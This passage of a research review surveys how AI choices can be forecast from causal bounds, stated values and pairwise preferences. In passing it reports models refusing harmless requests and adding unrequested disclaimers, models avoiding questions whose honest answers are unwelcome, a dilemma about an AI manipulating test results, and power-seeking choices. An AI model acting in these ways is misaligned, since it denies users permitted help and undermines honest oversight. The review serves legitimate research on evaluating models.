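$p$ matters even if the observer has seen thousands of patients with the right blood pressure, because the AI may believe in a hidden factor that affects both blood pressure and recovery. In that case, results from those patients don't carry over to the others. If the AI believed there was no such factor, it would expect success rates of 1.0 and 0.5 with the drug and choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a milder version, in which the bounds become tighter if a measured variable accounts for any such link. This depends on what the AI believes about hidden factors, so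 the observer needs some reason to think the AI shares the assumption.

An AI's behavior can also be easier to predict if it has experience of several environments. Suppose the new situation fixes both blood pressure and diet, and each already has its new value in 60% of patients, independently. Both have their new values in only 36% of patients, so the AI's choice can't be predicted. But if the AI is also grounded in a trial that fixed everyone's blood pressure, only diet varies there, and a difference in success rates above 0.67 is enough to predict the choice. Theorem 2 covers such combinations, and its bounds are never looser than those from the original environment alone. For a language model, a developer could write test scenarios in which a random half of the customers insist. The theorem would apply only if the model also had correct expectations about those scenarios.

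### Vaguer changes and less perfect agents

Theorem 3 covers an AI that knows which variables will change but not how. The observer then can't rule anything out, whatever the records contain. Theorem 4 adds knowledge of how common each context is in the new environment, which sometimes lets the observer rule something out. Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions about the agent. The table shows how each change affects the lower bounds in the medical example.

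| Situation | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded AI, blood pressure fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by 0.1 in total variation (estimated by random sampling) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% with blood pressure 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
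| Unknown change | −1 | −1 |

An AI might also ignore small differences in utility. The observer then has to show that the difference exceeds some threshold λ, not just zero.

In the proxy case, the lower bound is $0.9 \times P_d(Y=1, z) - 1$, which is negative for any data, so it never excludes a treatment. The observer would also need to know how often the AI counts a real failure as a success. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured utility, the lower bound returns to −1.

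Simple goals may be easy to identify from behavior. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025), Llama 3.1-8B played characters in a grid world, each with one of four motivations, such as wealth or speed, and one of nine moral outlooks. Classifiers trained on labeled episodes recovered the motivation from the character's actions 98–100% of the time, but the outlook only 34%. Accuracy fell when other models played the characters.

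### Fairness and harm as the agent sees them

A developer may also want to know whether an AI believes that its decisions are fair or harmful. Under one definition, decisions are fair if a person in group $z_0$ would have had the same expected utility as a member of group $z_1$, but nobody observes the same person in both groups. Theorem 5 shows that the difference in expected utility, in the agent's own model, can lie anywhere from $-e$ to $1-e$, where $e$ is the average utility for people in group $z_0$. If $e$ is 0.7, the range is −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and is 1 wide, so behavior can't show that an AI intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair.

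An alternative definition includes only the direct effect of group membership, with everything else held constant. Behavior somewhat narrows the range of possible values for this effect, but the range still always includes zero.

Beliefs about harm are less hidden. Harm here is the share of cases in which a baseline decision would have succeeded but the chosen one fails. If the baseline has success rate $e_0$ and the chosen decision has success rate $e_d$, harm must lie between $\max\{0, e_0 - e_d\}$ and $\min\{e_0, 1 - e_d\}$. The formula printed as Theorem 6 instead bounds the share of cases in which both succeed. Applied to harm, it would give the maximum value when both treatments always work. Without the second drug, the harm of choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 is between 0 and 0.4. In models A and B it is 0.2, because only type 3 would succeed with treatment 0 but fail with treatment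 1.

### How well the assumptions describe real agents

Ruling out actions is only as reliable as the assumption that the agent optimizes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B in mazes that it could see in full. The model's moves became less optimal as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered. One maze had a key but no door, so the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. An observer who assumed that the model was optimizing for the exit would have wrongly ruled out those detours. Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes, but an observer would have to check. Training can also break the assumption in a helpful way. Bellot and colleagues note that developers might train an AI never to take certain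 harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, which would change the forecast.

Grounding is just as demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any deterministic agent without memory that is less than optimal will do arbitrarily badly, relative to the best possible, on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. The agent chooses between goals such as making a transition happen exactly six times in nine attempts or exactly seven. If it prefers six to both five and seven, it acts as if the transition has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Where the agent performs well on such goals, the error of this estimate is at most

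$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, δ the allowed shortfall from the best possible success rate, and $P$ the true probability. With nine attempts, a 10% shortfall and $P$ = 0.5, that is about 0.09. Outside the transitions that pass, any world model inferred from behavior must differ from the real dynamics. An observer could thus assume grounding for the parts of a task where the agent has shown competence, and use wider bounds elsewhere.

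The bounds also don't depend on how often the AI chose each treatment. If an agent is grounded and has a known goal, its choices in the old environment follow from the outcome data, so watching them adds no information. The bounds are the same for two AIs with the same goal and training environment, even if one has model A and the other has model B. An observer can distinguish the two only by watching them under changed conditions.

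Such observation can reveal a lot, according to a theorem by Richens and Everitt that Levine explains in *Math for AI safety* (2026). Suppose that a share α of patients take the second drug, and the AI knows α but not who they are. With model A, it always chooses treatment 1. With model B, it expects success rates of $0.6 - 0.2\alpha$ for treatment 1 and $0.4 + 0.4\alpha$ for treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0 once α passes one-third. From the switching point, an observer can calculate that treatment 1's expected success rate minus treatment 0's is −0.4 at α = 1, and so predict the AI's choice there without ever giving everyone the drug. Repeating this with many interventions recovers nearly all of the causal model that matters to the agent's utility, if the agent responds close to optimally each time. The theorem assumes a known utility and unlimited exact queries, and Levine lists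 the number of samples needed as an open problem. If the utility is unknown too, behavior alone can't identify both it and the causal model.

### Worst cases and likely cases

Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover every behavior consistent with the data but don't show which is likely. Taking likelihood into account can change a forecast considerably. In the medical example, six outcomes are unknown: whether each of the two treatments works for types 2, 3 and 5 at blood pressure 1. These outcomes can combine in 64 ways. Treatment 1 is better in 42 of them, treatment 0 is better in 7, and the two tie in 15. Model B is the most extreme of the 7. An observer who considered all 64 equally likely would forecast treatment 1 with some confidence, although the theorem rules nothing out.

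Equal weights are only an assumption, and an AI's training may favor some models over others. The theorem shows that past behavior alone can't guarantee a forecast, which matters most when a single wrong forecast would do serious harm. Forecasts can still be useful without a guarantee, and one that is usually right may be enough to estimate how often an assistant will break a refund policy.

### Whether stated beliefs would narrow the range

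The obvious way to find out whether the AI has model A or B is to ask it how well each treatment would work with the drug. The theory takes the AI's goal as known, so it is more useful to ask what the AI expects to happen than what it values. Suppose it answers 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. If these beliefs guided its choice, the gap would be 0.6 and the AI would be strongly predictable. Even if the answers were inexact, the AI would still expect treatment 1 to work better as long as each answer was less than 30 percentage points from the belief that guides its choice.

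None of Bellot and colleagues' theorems uses anything the AI says, so they don't show that asking it would work. Bellot and colleagues also warn that an AI's words may not match its actions. Including its answers would require another assumption, similar to grounding, that what the AI says describes the model it acts on. Only experiments can establish how accurate the answers are, and they would have to show that the answers stay accurate in new situations.

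*Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) reports that the correlation between people's beliefs and their behavior is generally below 0.2, which suggests caution in forecasting an agent's behavior from its elicited values. However, the paper covers beliefs as general as "I believe in God", and it proposes that beliefs affect behavior when people draw a conclusion from them about what to do. A question about two treatments for a particular group of patients is much closer to the decision than such a general belief.

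## Stated values compared with choices in written scenarios

Several research groups have asked models what they value and compared the answers with the models' choices in written scenarios. Most report a poor match, but the size of the mismatch depends heavily on how they asked the questions and scored the answers.

### Agreeing with a value and picking the matching action

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tests models with ValueActionLens. A model first rates how far it agrees with a value in a given setting. In a separate query, it picks between two actions, one typical of someone who holds the value and one typical of someone who doesn't. The 132 settings combine 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, and the 56 values come from Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A language model wrote the two actions for each value in each setting,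 14,784 in all. Shen and colleagues asked each question in eight wordings and averaged the answers.

They scored seven models with

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + e}$$

Here $c$ is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value and picks the action that goes against it, and $e$ is the number of mismatches of either kind. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179. These scores look bad partly because the models endorse most values, and the formula ignores every case in which a model endorses a value and acts on it. Only 14% to 19% of all 7,392 pairs of answers and choices were mismatches.

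Neither figure shows whether asking the model improved the forecast. A forecaster who never asked could predict that the model will always pick the action that fits the value, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors that would produce. GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches, so its score implies that $c$ is about 740. Adding the 415 times it endorsed the value but picked the opposing action gives about 1,155 opposing actions. A forecaster who never asked would have made that many errors, almost the same as the 1,144 from relying on the model's answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, not asking would have been far better, with about 190 errors against 1,421. For Claude Sonnet 4, asking reduced the errors somewhat, from about 1,290 to 1,106.

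Some mismatches may also come from the labels. When 27 people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% of them correct. In one mismatch, about work in India, a model rejected the value "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Many managers do these things without caring about power, so the choice may not contradict the model's stated value.

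Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions and paraphrased each one ten times. They counted how often the model favored a given principle in its answers, and how often its choices in concrete versions of the questions followed that principle. The two shares differed by 0.371 on average for GPT-4.1 and by 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Noise accounts for some of this, because random errors don't cancel out when absolute differences are averaged. If a model favored a principle exactly half the time in both formats, and each share came from ten independent answers, the expected difference would still be about 0.18.

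The individual cases are more informative than the average. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. But it kept the car on course when swerving would kill two people, a limit that the general question had not revealed. Other pairs don't really test a stated value. In one, the model says whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then chooses between two dates as Peter or as Kate. GPT-4.1 picked the better-looking date as Peter and the richer one as Kate. That looks like a gender stereotype, but it doesn't contradict anything the model said about its own values.

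### Sixteen values in 3,000 dilemmas

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write dilemmas, and a random 3,000 of these make up the AIRiskDilemmas dataset. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials helping terminally ill patients.

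Each possible action is labeled with the values that support it. When the model picks an action, its values are counted as winning and those of the other action as losing. Chiu and colleagues ranked the values from these wins and losses using Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use for players. To get a stated ranking, they asked 1,200 questions, such as which of two named values is more important to uphold.

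The rank correlation between the two lists (1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed) was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the data show no detectable relation between the lists, even an inverse one. Misunderstood words probably don't explain the mismatch, since adding definitions hardly changed the stated rankings.

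The revealed rankings were also more consistent than the stated ones. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for revealed values and 0.550 for stated ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. But the stated figures measure agreement across five wordings of a question, while the revealed figures measure it across five subject areas, such as healthcare and education. It is hard to know how much of the gap comes from this difference in method.

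For forecasting, the most useful part of the work is a test on HarmBench, a benchmark that checks whether models can be induced to help with cybercrime, bioweapons and other misuse. None of these topics appears in the dilemmas. Across 28 models with published HarmBench scores, where a higher score means a safer model, six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation with safety:

| Value | Correlation with HarmBench safety score |
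|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16, so choices in the dilemmas seem to contain information about a quite different task. But the correlations are across models, so they don't show which requests a given model will wrongly accept. Many of the 28 models belong to the same few families, so they are not independent cases. Chiu and colleagues also did not try to predict HarmBench scores from stated values, so we don't know whether stated values would have predicted them any less well.

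They also report that Creativity raised the risk of power-seeking by a factor of 2.89 within the dilemmas. Both labels describe the same choice, so this number isn't a forecast of any further behavior.

### Letting models answer "it depends"

A model with no general preference between respect and justice still has to name one of them in a forced choice. Its answer may depend on the wording, but it counts as much in the ranking as a firm preference. Mahajan and colleagues argue that earlier studies mixed up preference and indifference in this way. They repeated the comparison on 24 models and in some conditions added two options, "equal" and "it depends". When asked for their stated values, the models chose one of these two options in 48% to 100% of comparisons.

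| Neutral answers allowed when stating values | Neutral answers allowed in dilemmas | Rank correlation between stated and revealed values |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| yes | no | higher for models generally; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| yes | yes | near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before building the rankings. When models could answer neutrally only while stating their values, the stated ranking therefore included only comparisons where they gave a non-neutral answer, and these agreed much better with their choices. More capable models also showed a closer match in this condition, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. This relation was absent when models could never answer neutrally.

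Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas removes most of the data on the models' choices. Gemma-3-4B called the two actions equal in about 70% of cases, and some Mistral models were neutral in almost all of them. A ranking of 16 values built from the few remaining choices is mostly noise, so the low correlations in the last row don't show that the models' choices conflict with their stated values.

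The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is still good evidence that forced answers had hidden some real agreement. Part of the rise could come from the wording, since the new questions describe the two values as being in conflict, which the questions in Chiu and colleagues' study did not. The higher correlation applies when the model must choose one of two actions. A deployed assistant can often ask a question, decline or hand the case to a human, so the frequency of its neutral answers might be more useful for forecasting its behavior than any ranking of values.

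Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value. This rarely made the model's choices fit the ranking better, and Claude models' choices consistently fit worse. If the models had already been acting on their stated rankings, repeating those rankings should have done no harm. However, 16 ranked values are a lot to apply at once. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

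### The same two tests for people and models

People don't always act on the values they profess either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 55 people in the United States the same two tests. In the first, the PVQ-40 questionnaire, respondents read 40 short portraits of people and rate how much each person is like them. The ratings give scores for ten of Schwartz's values, including security, benevolence and power. The second, ValAct-15k, has 15,000 questions that Huang and colleagues built from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offers four actions, each expressing a different value. In one, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new partner without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement, and focusing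 on how much the child will enjoy the day.

Eight people failed the attention checks. For the remaining 47, questionnaire scores correlated 0.41 with how often they chose each value's actions. For the models, the correlation was 0.32. Each correlation is over only ten values, so the difference between them means little. On this evidence, models are about as inconsistent as people between their stated values and their choices.

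The comparison between models is stronger evidence against questionnaires. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 in how often they chose each value, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The overall results for one model could therefore have been used to forecast those for the other nine almost perfectly, without questioning them. The questionnaire scores varied more between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, for example, had an average correlation of only 0.70 with those of the other models, but this difference did not show up in how often it chose each value.

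The options themselves may explain this. The average choices of models and people also correlated at 0.99, as one would expect if some actions were better advice than others. Proposing a meeting with the other parent, for example, is sensible for almost anyone, whatever they value most.

### Questionnaires checked against conversation

Users who ask for advice don't normally supply four options to choose from. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing a value if people who scored high on that value tended to identify with the reply. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight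 open models was to produce each reply, and used these probabilities to rank ten values and the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness.

Rankings from two questionnaires about the same values had an average correlation of 0.74, and rankings from two about the same traits had one of 0.77. Between a questionnaire and the replies, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.31 for values and 0.11 and 0.26 for traits. Results for individual models were erratic, partly because there are only five traits to rank. In people, questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they would identify with, so the low correlations for models are not simply due to the replies being unrelated to the questionnaires.

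Song and colleagues think that models can tell what the questionnaire items measure. When they asked models whether an item measured a particular value or trait, the mean F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83 for questionnaires but 0.09 for the replies. A model can recognize that "Has a forgiving nature" is about agreeableness and answer all such items in the same agreeable way. To test this, they reworded the items to make their themes less obvious, changing "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Traits then explained 0.24 of the variation in answers to the personality questionnaire, down from 0.49. For values, the share fell from 0.53 to 0.43, which could be chance.

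Song and colleagues also told models to answer as particular kinds of people, such as an old person or a left-wing person. The questionnaire answers generally shifted the way European survey data suggest they should, while the probabilities of the prewritten replies moved in no consistent direction. A model might write something different on its own, but at least some of the prewritten replies were plausible outputs. When the researchers mixed the five with ten of the model's own, the most likely prewritten reply typically ranked fourth of the 15.

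Questionnaires written for people may ask chatbots about the wrong things. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits that differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, produced five factors. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

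| Factor | Typical of a high score | Correlation of self-report with human ratings (95% interval) | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation of self-report with language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts and engages | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Deference | withholds judgment | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.62 | −0.11 |
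| Boldness | confident and opinionated | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | preambles and disclaimers | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The models' own answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, the factor people rated most reliably. Its reliability of 0.62 puts the noise ceiling at about 0.79. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it slightly below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

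The correlation for verbosity reached 71% of its ceiling, but with 25 models the interval still includes zero. The self-reports hardly correlated with the number of words the models wrote (0.12). A moderate correlation remains possible for any single factor. Twenty prompts are also few for measuring five habits. Like the HarmBench result, these correlations are across models, not within one.

The last column shows that self-reported responsiveness agreed fairly well with ratings by language models but not with ratings by people (p = 0.04 for the difference, without correction for multiple tests). Researchers who used only language models as judges could have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked.

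### Whether the questions are too general

Psychologists faced the same problem with people decades ago. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed the evidence and argued that an attitude predicts behavior well only if both concern the same action and target, and preferably the same context and time. Someone's attitude to the environment is a poor guide to whether they will take the bus next Tuesday, since the fare, weather and timetable matter too. Asking them about taking the bus next Tuesday predicts this much better. A general attitude is better suited to predicting behavior across many different acts, where the particular circumstances average out.

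*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that broad personality traits in people rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviors, while the intention to do a specific thing correlates about 0.47 with doing it. By that standard, many of the low correlations for models are unremarkable. This explanation, that general measures predict specific behavior poorly, fits Gu and colleagues' study well, because they compared general principles with single cases. It fits AIRiskDilemmas and ValAct-15k less well. Both add up thousands of choices, which a general attitude should predict better than single choices, and the match was still weak or absent.

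Kocielnik and colleagues tested the explanation on 11 models. They asked about the exact task to come, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in this card game, and also used standard Big Five items. The tasks covered risk-taking in the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, specific intentions correlated with risk-taking at 0.22 and with sycophancy at 0.47, and specific attitudes correlated with honesty at 0.67. The best Big Five correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. On implicit bias, the correlation with stated intention was −0.59, so models gave more stereotyped answers when they had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers had expected such a reversal from research on people, but it would still mislead anyone who relied on the stated intention to predict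 behavior.

Specific questions therefore help predict behavior, at least while the answers are still in the model's context. In separate conversations, the correlation largely disappeared for sycophancy. It persisted for implicit bias, where behavior was nearly identical from one conversation to the next, and for honesty, where behavior was partly consistent. The separate-conversation results are the relevant ones for a developer who questions a model before releasing it. Gu and colleagues had noticed the same effect and started a new chat for each prompt, because models otherwise tend to stay consistent with what they have just said. Results also varied widely between models. Even within one conversation, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a forecaster would have to test each model to find out whether its answers predict its behavior.

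Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched questions and choices even more closely. They turned questionnaire items into statements about giving advice, such as recommending that people who are upset with someone try to see that person's side. From these statements they generated about 2,300 scenarios, each with one action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Twenty-five models gave advice in their own words, and another model classified it. Self-reports still predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended something impulsive. A model's 20 answers to the same scenario agreed more than 91% of the time on average, even where people were evenly divided, so unstable behavior can't explain the mismatch.

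Unstable answers to the value questions may explain part of the gap in other studies. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked open models 206 questions from the World Values Survey and had the same models rate actions in matching scenarios. Most correlations between answers and ratings were between 0.1 and 0.3. Changing the prompt style or the order of the options often changed the stated answer, though less often in larger models, and an answer that varies with the layout can't predict much. But Contreras's items gave highly repeatable scores that still did not match behavior, so stable answers alone would not close the gap.

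The human comparison explains why a broad value is a weak guide to one choice, and why asking about the exact task can help. It doesn't explain why closely matched statements failed to predict choices in Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios, or why specific intentions stopped predicting sycophancy once they were no longer in the model's context.

### Choosing an action and taking it

In most of these studies, the model's "action" is choosing a letter from a short list of options. A model that chooses to report a deceptive AI in a dilemma has no tools to report anyone. *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* (Chen, Yu and Hu, 2026) measures data-sharing actions even less directly, with a questionnaire about how acceptable the model finds data sharing, given in the same session as the questions about values. Even so, how closely the stated values matched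 the questionnaire answers varied widely between models.

A written dilemma also identifies the decision for the model, lists the options and describes what is at stake. An airline assistant forty steps into an argument has to notice for itself that the next change to the booking would break a rule. The revealed preferences in these studies may therefore be closer to questionnaire answers than to records of work. If a model's stated values and dilemma choices disagree, that alone doesn't show which better predicts what it would do in the reservation database.

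Studies of free text come closer to observing actions, because a chatbot's reply is its action. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models state values, reason about them and then write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue often departed from the stated values even after explicit reasoning. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved its match with those values more reliably than intervening in the reasoning did.

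## Preferences from pairwise choices, tested on other tasks

In pairwise comparisons, a model chooses between options rather than describing itself as it would in a questionnaire. If the utilities fitted to those choices describe something the model pursues, they should help forecast its behavior when it isn't asked about its preferences. Researchers have tested this on advice, refusals, reading comprehension, agent tasks and writing.

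### How coherent the picks are

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models, 18 of them open, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes. These form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm chose which to ask about, favoring those whose answers would probably be most informative. The researchers gave each model every chosen pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always replies "A" counts as indifferent.

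The researchers then looked for cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Picking at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also had more definite preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their picks more accurately.

Choices between gambles also became more consistent. According to standard decision theory, the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The average departure from this rule shrank as models became more capable, even when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as for the outcome of the next presidential election.

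For goods that come in quantities, such as lives saved in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of units of good $X$. If two goods have the same slope $a$, then $N$ units of $X$ are worth as much as $M$ units of $Y$ when

$$\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

With $a = 1$, a difference of 2.3 between the two constants makes ten units of $X$ worth one unit of $Y$. That is about the rate they calculated for GPT-4o between lives in the United States and lives in Japan, though the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Because the rate depends exponentially on the difference, small errors in the difference change it a lot. An error of 0.5 would turn the ten into about six or sixteen.

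Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when it is working on a task. They presented 50 outcomes to five models, first as bare questions and then as decisions within the task of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.96. For example, saving a life generally ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

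Exchange rates between outcomes moved more across settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in the highest of five measurements as in the lowest. Comparing the extremes of noisy measurements exaggerates the spread, and the typical shift between two settings was a factor of 1.55. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other settings. A forecaster can therefore expect the broad order of a model's preferences to hold in another setting, but not its finer distinctions.

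Fitting one utility per outcome also assumes that the model has a single ranking, with some noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open models. The models repeatedly compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of trials in which a model picks $i$ over $j$. If every option has one utility and the same kind of noise, and a model usually picks $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$, then

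$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

The models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The Thurstonian form that Mazeika and colleagues use gives each option its own variance, so it can break the inequality, but it can't produce a cycle like this one.

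Chawla and colleagues could often predict held-out picks better with a mixture of rankings than with a single ranking, as if the model drew one of several rankings each time it answered. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. It is hard to call all of these rankings value systems, since OLMo 3 7B needed almost five just to compare city populations. The seven models are fairly small (7 to 35 billion parameters), so the result is compatible with very few cycles in the largest models.

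### Naming a choice and taking on a task

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities guide decisions. They asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire if it could save only one, and compared the answer with the utilities of the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. With ten paintings to choose from, a random answer would match 10% of the time, so utilities from pairwise choices predict free-text answers well. They could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. Mazeika and colleagues take the match between answers and utilities as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. This conclusion goes further than the test supports, because the model only says what it would prefer and its answer has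 no consequences.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), each of 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one it had chosen. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. When lengths were matched across tasks, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and all 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models (r = −0.67), so coherent choices are not limited to hypothetical outcomes.

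The researchers also let the models write about anything they liked, then had a language model turn that writing into questions that would call for similar responses. Nearly every model preferred these questions to any category of real Quora question. This suggests a link between what models write about when given free choice and which questions they pick. The link may be weaker than it looks, because a language model wrote these questions while people wrote the Quora ones, and the models also favored well-written questions in general.

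Wang and colleagues studied which tasks a model chooses, not how well it performs them. An agent that picks its next job from a queue might well show the same preferences, but most assistants work on whatever the user gives them.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models' preferences predict their behavior in separate queries that don't ask about those preferences. They asked five frontier models, labeled A to E, which of two entities they preferred. The 72 entities formed 2,556 pairs, and each model saw every pair five times. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer, and this ranking correlated with the one based on Elo ratings at 0.91 to 0.92.

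| Task | What the model had to do | Relation to its preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Donation advice, pairs | say which of two entities a user should give to | correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Donation advice, lump sum | divide $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusals of donation advice | the same pairs, with no pressure to comply | more refusals for less-preferred entities, 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
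| BoolQ | answer yes/no questions about a passage to win money for an entity | 0.55 for B, 0.64 for C, −0.24 for D, nothing detectable for A and E |
| GAIA | solve short assistant tasks with tools to benefit an entity | no significant difference in any model |
| Cybench | solve hacking challenges to benefit an entity | no significant difference in any model |

The pairwise advice task is nearly the same as the preference question, with the same entities and format. Models were also told in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have led them to use their own preferences. Dividing a sum of money differs more from the preference question, and the correlation there was still high.

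These correlations don't show whether questioning a particular model improves forecasts of its advice. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, so the average advice of other models might forecast a new model's advice about as well as questioning it would.

To measure refusals, Slama and colleagues repeated each donation question until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. When both entities ranked low, refusals rose by more than the sum of the separate effects of each entity's low ranking. Models C, D and E also gave different reasons for refusing, calling the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving their most-preferred entities but in only 51% to 61% of those involving their least-preferred ones.

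For BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, the researchers registered their criteria before the experiment. They tested the same hypothesis on two sets of questions, so they halved the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. An effect in fewer than two models would count as no evidence of a general pattern, in two as weak evidence, in three as moderate, and in four or five as strong. Models B and C passed, which makes the evidence weak. Model D's result went in the opposite direction, missing the threshold on the larger set (p = 0.044) but meeting it on the smaller one.

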